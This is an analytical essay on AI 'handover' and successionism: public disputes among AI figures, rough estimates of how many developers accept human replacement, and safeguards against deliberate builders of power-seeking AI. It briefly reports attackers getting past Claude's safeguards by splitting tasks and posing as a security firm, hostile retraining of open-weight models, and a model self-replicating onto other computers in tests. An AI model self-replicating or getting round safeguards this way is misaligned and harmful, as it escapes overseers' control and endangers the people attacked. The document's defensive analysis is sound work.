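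Adelstein thinks that before people hand control to AIs, they should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should also be excellent philosophers with stable preferences, open to changing their minds, and vastly more intelligent than people. They should have done well at smaller jobs first, such as running a company. No present AI meets these conditions, and someone who took them seriously wouldn't smuggle a model out of a laboratory. But Adelstein also thinks his arguments should make people somewhat wary of short-term measures to prevent handover, since such measures make it less likely that handover will ever happen.

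One method Adelstein favours is giving digital minds political rights. They would eventually be numerous enough to make nearly all the decisions, which he considers squarely within the liberal tradition. However, democracy relies on nobody being able to manufacture voters. If each copy of an AI had a vote, a company could win an election by renting more computers. Adelstein recognises the danger that someone would build AIs to serve their own interests. He suggests an international project to build the AIs that would govern, or a requirement that several different AIs agree.

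He answers the complaint that handover would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that human control could disenfranchise far more digital minds. He adds that people already delegate power to elected representatives and don't expect a vote on which cancer treatments researchers develop. As a compromise, he suggests that humans could keep the solar system while AIs govern the rest of the universe.

The comparisons are incomplete because voters can remove a representative and patients can refuse treatment, but people might be unable to remove superintelligent AIs or refuse their decisions after a handover. Adelstein's compromise would leave people a great deal, but they would have to trust the AIs to honour it.

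He also has to explain how anyone would know that an AI had discovered moral truths and not just a view it happened to endorse. He answers that we would ask it, once we were confident of its philosophical ability. But an AI can be good at philosophy without being honest, and a scheming AI with that ability would give an especially convincing answer. His answer therefore depends mostly on the condition that the AI is not scheming, and nobody yet knows how to be sure that an AI meets it.

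Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, has written that "human takeover might ..." This claim is narrower than support for handing control to AI, but people easily mistake it for that. AI Frontiers quotes it along with his remarks that "humans suck" and that today's AIs are "really nice and ethical," but acknowledges that he was comparing AI rule with rule by one person, not with democracy.

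Someone can think a dictator would be worse than an AI and want neither to rule. The comparison is also difficult because present AIs' good behavior is weak evidence of how an AI that had seized power would act, since that AI would already have shown it was willing to take power without permission. Even so, Davidson's claim could lead an engineer to release a model as the lesser evil if she believed her employer was about to use AI to seize power.

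### The charge of an insider threat

*Suicidal Compassion*, by Dan Hendrycks, appeared in AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which publishes AI Frontiers, so the publisher has a side in the dispute. He has also advised xAI, which Musk runs, and Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang led before he joined Meta. Both men appear in the dispute. AI Frontiers prints other opinions too, including an essay that argues it is too early to ban legal personhood for AIs.

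In security work, an insider threat is someone who could misuse the access their job gives them. Hendrycks argues that the influence of utilitarianism at AI companies is a severe threat of this kind. He accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. He worries that they might have to choose between guaranteed human survival and a chance of vastly more wellbeing, and would take the chance.

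He supports this with a distinction that he says Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes used. "X-risk" meant a threat to all intelligent life that began on Earth, AIs included, while "hx-risk" meant a threat to humans in particular. If happy AIs replaced us, that would be a disaster only in the second sense. This exposes a limit of Bostrom's argument for patience, since a utilitarian who followed it would take great care to choose the right AI but not necessarily to keep people alive. The distinction itself is harmless, though, and anyone who wants to prevent human extinction needs a term for that risk.

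Hendrycks's evidence about individuals is weaker. Much of it is about people at Anthropic who lived with or married leaders of effective altruism. These ties show that the movement has influence at the company, but they don't show that these people share their housemates' or spouses' views on extinction. He gives no example of a utilitarian who tried to release a model or weaken its safeguards.

Calling a philosophy an insider threat also makes the category very broad. Utilitarians have spent a lot of money on malaria nets, and many work on AI safety because they fear extinction. Hendrycks proposes that once AI can do more of the research, the government should block utilitarian influence within AI companies. Unlike a rule about beliefs, a rule about who may copy a model would apply to our engineer whatever she believed, even if she kept it to herself.

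AI Frontiers offers an alternative called Eigenism, under which each person should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This fits how most people feel about their children, and it wouldn't require humanity to step aside for strangers. But what it requires depends on whom people feel connected to. Someone who talks to an AI companion all day might feel closer to it than to most human beings, and Eigenism could then require them to protect it.

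### November 2026

The public dispute began more with people who were resigned to handing control to AI than with people who wanted to. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called the "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share "the intuition that it is inevitable," rather than a belief that it is good.

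On 11 November the writer Ruxandra Teslo published *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay about her first three weeks in San Francisco. It begins with an employee of a major AI laboratory who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome." He could see no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he thought AI rule much better than everyone dying. In the terms used earlier, he predicted and accepted handover but didn't prefer it to human control.

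Teslo distinguishes people like him from the few who would welcome extinction. Most of the people she describes want humanity to survive. She objects that even the outcome they consider good would leave people comfortable but dependent, with no say in where civilisation is going. She also objects that nobody has explained how most of humanity would consent to it.

She also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could ever be satisfied of that. Her question is a good one, but Alexander's condition still matters because anyone who holds to it has a reason to oppose releasing any AI that hasn't met it.

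A week later OpenAI published Ball's lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which states that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's. At Harvard he had said that he despised the consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy." He argued that its adherents had overestimated how fast AI would displace people, since unemployment was much lower than they would have predicted for AI this capable. This is good evidence that they were wrong about the speed, but they could still be right about the eventual outcome. Ball conceded that he might be mistaken and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, many principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

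On 19 November, AI Frontiers published a sharper attack, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). Williams argues that effective altruists have become too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI have the future, and that "humanists" should lead instead.

Executives had also started to speak up. At a New York Times conference earlier in the month, Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea." The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that he said a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to lose all control over the future to get it. On 22 November, Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He was responding to a mathematical breakthrough by Anthropic, a Meta competitor.

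### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

Neither man had named Anthropic as a supporter of handover, but Axios did on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a common view inside the company that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, she wrote that "some employees" had come to agree that people will safely give such systems authority, and that in many cases they should.

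"Some employees" could mean five people or five hundred. The view she describes also combines a prediction with a preference. Unnamed sources are often the only way to learn what people say inside a company, but readers can't tell whether these sources work there or what they might gain by talking. Mills also cited a slide from several years ago, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box." It's hard to know how seriously anyone meant this, and "in a box" implies that the AI would not have the final say.

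An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination." The Chinese outlet ifeng, in *Anthropic CEO Rejects Claim About AI Taking Over Human Will* (2026), also reported that he said the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. Axios stood by its report.

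According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei's denial concerned letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought society might need limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever more capable AIs, but he did not say where to set them. Anthropic had told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September.

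He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning," because they repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products. He had a point, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and political favour, and Anthropic had gone public only a week before. Handing control to AI is also unpopular. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, had just said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." Rivals therefore benefit from associating Anthropic with the idea, and Amodei has reason to deny it whatever he believes, so none of these public statements is strong evidence of what the speaker privately thinks.

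OpenAI made its position official on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the commitment means little until they say where the limit is.

### Whether the denial fits his earlier remarks

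Amodei had been discussing AI authority in public for years, so critics didn't have to rely on Axios's sources. Mills collected several of Amodei's remarks, which differ a good deal in how much power he would give to AI.

| What Amodei said | How close it comes to handover |
|---|---|
| In "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" (February 2026) | He wants AI to make certain decisions, which a government could presumably take back |
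| Democracies may need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies use them first (February 2026) | He would let machines use force, but in a government's service |
| AIs will lead research projects and give orders to humans (November 2024) | He is predicting how laboratories will work |
| AIs might distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people (2024) | This is the closest, though he offered it as one possible economy and said the AIs' judgement could derive from human values |

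Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if humans made worse decisions. That is hard to reconcile with a general wish to hand control to AI. As The Straits Times notes, his post did not address the earlier remarks, and it would have been more convincing if it had.

His distinction between governing and doing tasks may also be hard to maintain. If AIs drafted every law, ran every bank and wrote every briefing, ministers could still sign the papers without understanding them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears roughly this, a world in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science. The result could be much the same as handing control to AI, even if nobody had chosen to do so.

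In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely challenges the denial on different grounds. He argues that a democratic process would start by asking the public whether to build AI that can replace their labour at all. He also cites a remark from February, when Amodei suggested that representative governments might help to write the principles that guide Claude, but said he wouldn't do this today "because the legislative process is so slow." That does look like a sacrifice of legitimacy for efficiency. But it is evidence that Amodei wants to keep decisions at Anthropic, and a chief executive who is reluctant to share power with legislatures may be just as reluctant to give it to AI.

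On 5 December Connor Williams, who had written the November attack on effective altruism, returned to the subject in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026). He says it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover.

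Williams defines the view as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over our species' future. None of the remarks Mills collected goes that far. They support the weaker inference that Amodei expects AI to take over a great many decisions and welcomes some of this. His colleagues' statements are better evidence of their own views than of his, and an estimate about the wider community can't establish what he believes.

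Anthropic's conduct will be more informative than his essays. Early in November the company said it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next generation of models without people who meaningfully supervise and understand the work. Working without that supervision would also be faster, which tempts both Anthropic and its competitors.

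## How many AI developers hold these views

People who warn about successionism in the AI industry mostly rely on quotations, but a few percentages also circulate. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicide, estimates that about 5 percent of AI professionals accept human extinction because AI will be fitter than we are, and about 10 percent because it will be morally better. Connor Williams, the critic of effective altruism, credits Ruxandra Teslo with an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. These figures are personal impressions. More careful surveys have covered thousands of researchers, but none seems to have included a question about whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

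### Where the percentages come from

Dan Hendrycks gives both of Critch's figures in his AI Frontiers essay on utilitarianism. The 5 percent think that AI will be "more fit for survival than humans," and that we should embrace this and "just go extinct like almost all species eventually do." The 10 percent think that "the universe will be a better place if we let it replace us entirely." In terms of the five attitudes, the 5 percent predict and accept replacement, while the 10 percent prefer it. Neither figure measures how many people promote replacement or would hurt anyone to bring it about.

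In 2024, Critch explained his similar estimate that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, were okay with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. He based it on his recollection of conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. He had not asked them all a fixed question and counted the answers.

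The newer figures don't fit the older range very well. In 2024 Critch had in mind several kinds of people, including some who were angry at humanity and some who would sacrifice it for an AI they loved. The newer figures cover only two motives, yet they add up to 15 percent if nobody has both, and to 10 percent only if everyone in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one. Critch may have raised his estimate, or the numbers may be rough, since the difference between 5 and 10 percent is 15 people if "hundreds" of colleagues means 300.

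The advantage of his method is that people may tell a colleague in private what they would not write on a form. But he is known for writing about extinction, so he probably hears more about it than most people do, and some colleagues may enjoy shocking him.

Hendrycks uses the figures to argue that utilitarian thinking is more common than accelerationism among the leaders of AI companies. But Critch was estimating the views of AI professionals in general, so the figures can't support a claim about leaders. The 10 percent figure is also not an estimate of how many are utilitarians. Someone might expect AIs to be morally better than us because they would be more honest or less cruel, without believing that morality is about maximising happiness.

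The 30 to 40 percent figure is harder to assess. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her November essay. She found handover "alarmingly common" there among people who want humanity to survive, and she cites *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, as the most concrete account of it. Someone can learn from three weeks of conversation that a view is easy to find, but can hardly tell whether 15 or 35 percent of a community holds it.

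The figure also covers different people and a different question from Critch's, so the two shouldn't be added together. The AI safety community includes academics, campaigners and charity staff, and many AI developers don't belong to it. Supporting a handover isn't one of the five attitudes to human replacement, because humans live on after a handover. "Supports" might also include people who are only resigned to it, like the laboratory employee Teslo quotes.

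Teslo thinks successionism is not a common position, although she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, also doesn't think the belief is common in those companies, though she finds some of the remarks she has heard troubling. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi about a man at a conference workshop who was tired of hearing people worry about humans after the arrival of advanced AI. His own worry was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", and by monkeys he meant humans. Another influential person told her he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

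Jaron Lanier, who has described people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, also considers them few. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he adds that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence." Teslo, Sun and Lanier move in overlapping circles, so they may have met some of the same people. Their agreement that the view is rare is still more convincing because all three were alarmed by what they heard and had no obvious reason to play it down, though "rare" could mean 1 percent or 10 percent.

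### What the surveys asked

The longest-running surveys of AI researchers, by AI Impacts, began in 2016. Its *FAQ* says the group pays respondents and keeps its invitations vague so that people can't easily decide whether to answer based on their opinions about risk. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked researchers to name their main worry in their own words. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned a much smaller group about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

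| Survey | Answers | Share of those invited | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or something similar? | Median answer of 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 | 4% | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 | 10% | When should we build AGI? | 23% said as fast as possible |

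O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started and 5,318 finished, and they analysed 4,260 of the responses.

The 5 percent and the 3 percent don't conflict, because they come from different questions. A woman might think there is a 5 percent chance that her house will flood one day and still worry more about the mortgage. Of the 3,718 researchers who named a worry, 3.4 percent, or about 126 people, gave existential risk. Another 4 percent mentioned keeping AI aligned or under control, and 1 percent mentioned humans losing their power or purpose. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that academics and people in industry named existential risk about equally often. The most common worry, at 10.6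 percent, was that people would deliberately use AI to do harm. One respondent wasn't worried about a rogue superintelligence, but about how people would use much stupider AI for their own benefit.

### Expecting it and welcoming it

We can't tell from any of these answers whether a researcher would mind being replaced. In 2024 Critch put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at about 85 percent, and he was running a healthcare company partly to help keep the economy working for human beings. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, told Axios that he shares the fear of AI rapidly improving itself (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Both men give their forecasts as warnings. But Guillaume Verdon puts the risk of catastrophe near zero and is at peace with purely synthetic successors. Using estimates of extinction risk to identify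 successionists would therefore wrongly include Critch and miss Verdon.

The wording of the surveys also gives successionists no way to record their view. In one question, AI Impacts gives human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. A respondent who would welcome extinction has to accept that description or count extinction under a different outcome, and readers of the results could not tell which he did. Another question combines extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, so an answer of 10 percent might come from someone who dreads mass death or someone who expects a comfortable life under AI rule.

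In the first survey, 355 researchers assigned probabilities to good and bad outcomes from advanced AI. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, cautioned that even those who thought an extremely bad outcome likely might not support safety research, because they might think the situation hopeless. They would expect the outcome and perhaps accept it, without preferring it.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers only about their worries. A researcher who looked forward to being replaced might have answered that nothing worried him, as 1.4 percent did, or that progress might stall, which was the main worry of 1 percent. Most people who gave these answers probably had more ordinary reasons, like the one who wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software."

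Field came closer to measuring what researchers want. Of the respondents, 23 percent wanted AGI as fast as possible, 28 percent soon but not as fast as possible, 42 percent eventually but not soon, and 7 percent never. In industry, 36 percent wanted it as fast as possible, but only 18 people from industry took part, so that was at most five or six people.

The people who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who never wanted it tended to disagree. This is good evidence against treating a desire for AGI soon as a sign of successionism. Many of the people with that desire apparently think of AI as a tool they could control.

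Field also found that 57 percent agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that we should care about. A successionist would agree, but so would many people who want humans to survive. The sample included only ten AI safety researchers, but they agreed more strongly than any other group and none of them wanted AGI as fast as possible, which shows that people can care about AIs and still be cautious about building them.

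Developers are clearly more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but without a poll that asks both groups whether they want AI to replace humans, nobody can say how much more common that wish is among developers. It would be surprising if many members of the public wanted this. O’Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. They reported that 28 percent of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9 percent of the researchers, and 36 percent saw no way in which AI could improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of researchers. Another British poll asked people to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, and about 9 percent mentioned AI.

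### Why the answers might be wrong

Journalists repeat striking quotations, which makes the views in them seem more common than they are. Larry Page's remark about digital life, made at a party, appears in *Life 3.0*, the Wall Street Journal, Futurism, AI Frontiers and elsewhere, but it is evidence of only one person's view. Much of the literature on successionism quotes the same few people (Page, Sutton, Verdon and Faggella), so the number of articles doesn't show how many people hold the view.

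Some remarks are also at least partly jokes. The man who called us monkeys seems to have meant it, but he was also joking, and a listener who is writing about extinction may remember the joke better than the qualifications that followed.

Answers may also depend on which scenario a person has in mind. "Would it be acceptable for AI to replace humanity?" might suggest robots killing everyone, or people slowly merging with machines over ten thousand years, and someone could accept one and reject the other. A useful survey would have to ask about such cases separately. For example, it might describe a world in which people freely chose to have fewer and fewer children until only AIs were left, and then one in which AIs took over from people who wanted to go on living. It would also need to avoid specialist language. Field found that 63 percent of his respondents had never heard of the term "instrumental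 convergence" or knew only the name.

Developers who fear for their jobs may hide these views, which would tend to make estimates too low, and Michael Druggan's departure from xAI may have increased that fear. Social pressure can also make estimates too high. Sun describes a Silicon Valley culture where "doomers" have the lowest status and companies win admiration by announcing that they will automate all human labour. An engineer who wants to impress people at a party there may sound more relaxed about the end of humanity than he is. The same engineer might hide his real opinion from a survey, so estimates based on conversations, like Critch's, would be too high and those based on surveys too low.

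Another problem is that some people don't answer the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read AI Impacts' questions and declined to take part. AI Impacts thinks few people refuse because of their opinions. It also has a good argument that enthusiasts didn't produce its result, since respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent.

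That argument wouldn't help with a question about replacement, where the people of interest are a small minority. Suppose 6 percent of developers would welcome replacement. If they were half as likely as others to answer, they would make up about 3 percent of the answers. If they were twice as likely to answer, because they enjoy talking about it, they would make up about 11 percent. Either is possible when 96 of every 100 people invited don't end up in the results.

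Who counts as a developer also matters a great deal. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had posted papers on AI, including scientists in other fields who use it and social scientists who study it. In their sample, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations. Critch talked with colleagues in the field, and Sun talked with researchers at a handful of companies. Hardly anyone in the London sample could release a dangerous model from one of those companies, whatever they believed.

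For that risk, the relevant group might be the 50 people at a company who are able to copy its best model. If they are typical of a profession in which 5 percent accept extinction, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95^50,

or about 92 percent. If the true share is 1 percent, the chance is about 39 percent. The figure of 50 is invented, and accepting extinction is a long way from stealing a model to bring it about. But a company can't assume that a view is absent from its most sensitive jobs just because it is rare in the profession.

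### A survey that protects the people who answer

Statisticians can ask embarrassing questions without learning any individual's answer. Suppose a survey asks developers whether they would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. Each developer tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes, whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. An employer who sees a yes can't tell whether the developer meant it or just got heads.

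The researchers can still work out the total. If p is the share who hold the view and y is the share who say yes, then about half of the respondents say yes because of the coin, and a fraction p of the other half say yes because they mean it:

y = 1/2 + p/2, so p = 2y − 1.

If 53 percent say yes, about 6 percent hold the view.

The coin gives good but not complete protection. Of every 100 developers, 53 say yes, including all six who hold the view. A developer's yes therefore raises the chance that she holds the view from 6 percent to about 11 percent, which is very weak grounds for firing her.

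The price is precision, because half of the answers carry no information. With n respondents, the standard error of the estimate, which measures how far chance alone is likely to throw it off, is

2 × √(y(1 − y)/n).

With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. The 95 percent range extends nearly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 0 to 12 percent. A survey of that size couldn't show whether Critch's figures were about right or whether practically nobody held the view.

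Reducing the standard error to 1.25 points would take about 6,400 respondents and narrow the range to about 3.5 to 8.5 percent. If people answered a direct question honestly, about 360 respondents would give the same precision. At the 4 percent response rate in London, 6,400 answers would require 160,000 invitations, and O'Donovan and colleagues found only 165,226 authors in their search. At AI Impacts' response rate of 15 percent, about 43,000 invitations would be enough. The method is therefore practical for the profession as a whole, but a single company might not employ enough researchers.

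The coin-flip method also depends on people following the rules. Under those rules, only someone who got tails and doesn't hold the view says no, so a nervous employee who gets heads may say no to be safe. If just 2 percent of those who get heads do this, the share saying yes falls from 53 to 52 percent, and the estimate falls from 6 to 4 percent. The method would still be better than guessing from what people say at parties, because it removes one reason to lie, but it doesn't account for people who never open the invitation.

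### What the numbers support

**Predicting replacement.** Many researchers take the possibility seriously. At least half of those who answered AI Impacts' survey in 2023 gave extinction or something like it a chance of 5 percent or more, and Field reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents to its surveys put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. But someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance expects it not to happen, so these figures don't show that most researchers predict replacement. The figures are also old, and AI has since become much better at acting alone. Axios points out that the conditions behind such estimates changed dramatically in a single year.

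**Accepting or preferring it.** Only Critch gives percentages for these attitudes, and the accounts of Sun, Teslo and Lanier are about equally consistent with his figures and with 1 percent. A reasonable guess is that a few percent of AI developers hold one attitude or the other. Several witnesses have met people in the industry who do, but the evidence is too weak to present 5 or 10 percent as a finding. Handover has more support, at least in the part of San Francisco that Teslo visited, but the figure of 30 to 40 percent rests on no better evidence than Critch's.

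There isn't even an informal estimate of how many AI developers promote human replacement by AI. The evidence consists of named people such as Sutton and Faggella, who publicly argue for succession, and their audiences, who may or may not agree with them. The number of researchers who want AGI as fast as possible doesn't measure support for succession, because most of them may be hoping for cures and cheap energy.

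No survey is likely to measure how many AI developers intend harm, since a person who planned to kill people would have every reason to lie about it. Even if researchers asked 4,260 people and all of them truthfully said no, the true share could still be as high as about one in 1,400, by the usual 95 percent standard. Among the 165,226 authors on the London list, that would be more than a hundred people.

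## Laws and safeguards against a deliberate builder

Surveys can't identify the few people who would build a power-seeking AI on purpose, so defences have to work without anyone knowing who they are. The defences that help depend on how a person gets access to a powerful model. An AI company's customer can use the model only on the company's computers, while someone with an open-weight model has their own copy. An engineer at a leading laboratory may be able to use a model that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

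### A customer of an AI company

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that companies protect their models with several layers of safeguards, since no single layer is reliable. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Filters scan what the user types and what the model answers, and "circuit breakers" interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests work on a weapon. Some systems with these protections withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded.

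Safeguards that work well against a person at a keyboard may not stop a program that can make tens of thousands of attempts, so the company also has to monitor its users and close the account of anyone who keeps trying. Hendrycks and colleagues propose adding "know-your-customer" checks like those at banks. A virologist who proved her identity could get help that the company withholds from new anonymous accounts, and a banned user would need a new identity to come back.

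These checks verify a customer's identity but reveal little about their intentions. Aum Shinrikyo's trained virologist might well have passed them. The proposal would also let companies remove some safeguards for business customers, and a rich cult can register a business to qualify.

Monitoring has caught serious attackers, though not always before they broke into their targets. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm. Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts, but by then the group had broken into a few of the organisations.

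A ten-day delay might be tolerable with an agent like ChaosGPT, because closing the account stops it. The delay would be more serious if the agent used those days to install an open-weight model on other people's computers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's tests.

### Someone with an open-weight model

None of this stops a person who has downloaded a model and can retrain it. Some researchers are therefore trying to make models that stay safe even after hostile retraining, but others often defeated the early methods by changing small details of the retraining.

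In a 2025 experiment, EleutherAI, AISI and others got better results by removing texts about biological threats from the training data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, but they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

This method is promising against biological weapons because a model can do most useful work without knowing much about dangerous viruses. It is much less promising against power-seeking, because a power-seeking agent needs to plan, write programs and persuade people, and a developer who removed those abilities would remove most of what makes the model useful.

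Governments could instead try to control the computers. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that recorded each chip's buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer said. Chips could also report their rough location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad. They concede that these measures would reduce smuggling but not end it. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order made companies report very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

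Oversight of this kind would work best against someone who wanted to train a leading model from scratch. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws, would need

10^26 / 10^15 = 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 13,000 chips running for three months. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily spot an undeclared data centre.

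Retraining an existing model takes far less. Training uses roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The researchers who made GPT-4o hostile used 6,000 examples. If each example had 500 tokens and the model had a trillion parameters, one pass through them would take

6 × 10^12 × (6,000 × 500) = 1.8 × 10^19 operations,

or about five hours of one chip's work. A model that size wouldn't fit on one chip, so the builder would need several for a shorter time, but no inspector would notice. Controls on chips could still limit how many copies of the agent the builder could run.

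### Whether to release the weights

Because a model is so hard to control after release, Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. They think releasing such a model publicly could be worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are more likely than governments to make a biological weapon. A similar agreement could cover models that pass tests of self-replication.

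The paper compares this agreement to the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a worrying precedent because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. But a ban on publishing weights would be easier to enforce than a ban on making something, since nobody can publish a model in secret. Deciding where to set the limit would be harder, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. The ban would also need China's agreement, since Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

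There is a serious case for open release. Guillaume Verdon's main concern is that one company or government could control AI, and open release makes that harder. It also helps safety research. Turner, Soligo and colleagues could study how training on bad advice makes a model hostile because they could retrain open-weight models and look inside them.

The argument most relevant to a deliberate builder is that many defenders with good AI can contain one attacker. If everybody has the same model, a lone builder faces thousands of security teams that have more computers and can look for holes in their own systems first. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its systems. The argument is strongest for software, because a company can often repair every copy of a program within days, and weaker for diseases, because there is no comparable way to repair people.

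The earlier calculation gives a rough test of this argument. When the chance of catastrophe is small, it is roughly proportional to the number of people with access multiplied by each attempt's chance of success. If releasing a model gave a thousand times as many people access to dangerous abilities, better defences would have to cut each attempt's chance of success by more than a factor of a thousand to make everyone safer.

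Most defenders can also use closed models, so open release accounts for only part of their strength. Developers who check their customers could exempt defenders from the guardrails that hindered Hugging Face. They could also give defenders a model several months before publishing its weights. This would keep much of the benefit of openness, though it wouldn't help against an attack that defenders couldn't prepare for.

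### Someone inside the laboratory

An insider may be able to skip all of these defences. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some employees might publish a model's weights because they believe everyone should have access to technology, or because they think AIs should be free. The paper recommends "least privilege," giving people access only to what their work requires. It argues that companies should aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, but not the most capable governments. Keeping those governments out could take years and would drive away many foreign researchers.

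Ordinary corporate security can miss an insider for a long time. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computers. They alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, after copying the contents into a notes program to avoid detection. A large model's weights would be much harder to move unnoticed than those documents because they take up far more space.

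Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its most protected models' weights, and requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. It also said its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders. A company can slow such insiders down, but it needs some employees to maintain the controls, and those employees know how to get round them.

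Requiring two people to approve an action can still make a large difference. Suppose 50 employees can copy a model, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being willing to release it. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is about one in 200. If two have to agree, each of the 1,225 possible pairs has a one in 100 million chance of containing two willing people, so the chance that such a pair exists is about one in 80,000.

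This assumes that one employee's willingness is independent of another's. Friends often share beliefs, and one may persuade the other, so the two approvals should come from different teams. A colleague who approves every request without reading it adds no protection. Nor does an AI agent working for the person who made the request, which matters at companies where AI does much of the programming.

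Internal controls are weakest against the people in charge. A chief executive who thought a model was a worthy successor to humanity could change the rules or order both approvers to agree. Protection would then have to come from employees who refused, from the board, or from the law.

### Screening staff for their beliefs

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI companies from hiring dangerous people. They propose that governments help the companies vet applicants and loosen the anti-discrimination laws that now limit background checks. They also want companies to share information about people they fired as high security risks. In a later essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks went further and wrote that the government "should not allow extreme beliefs" to guide AI development, but he doesn't explain how to identify the people who hold them.

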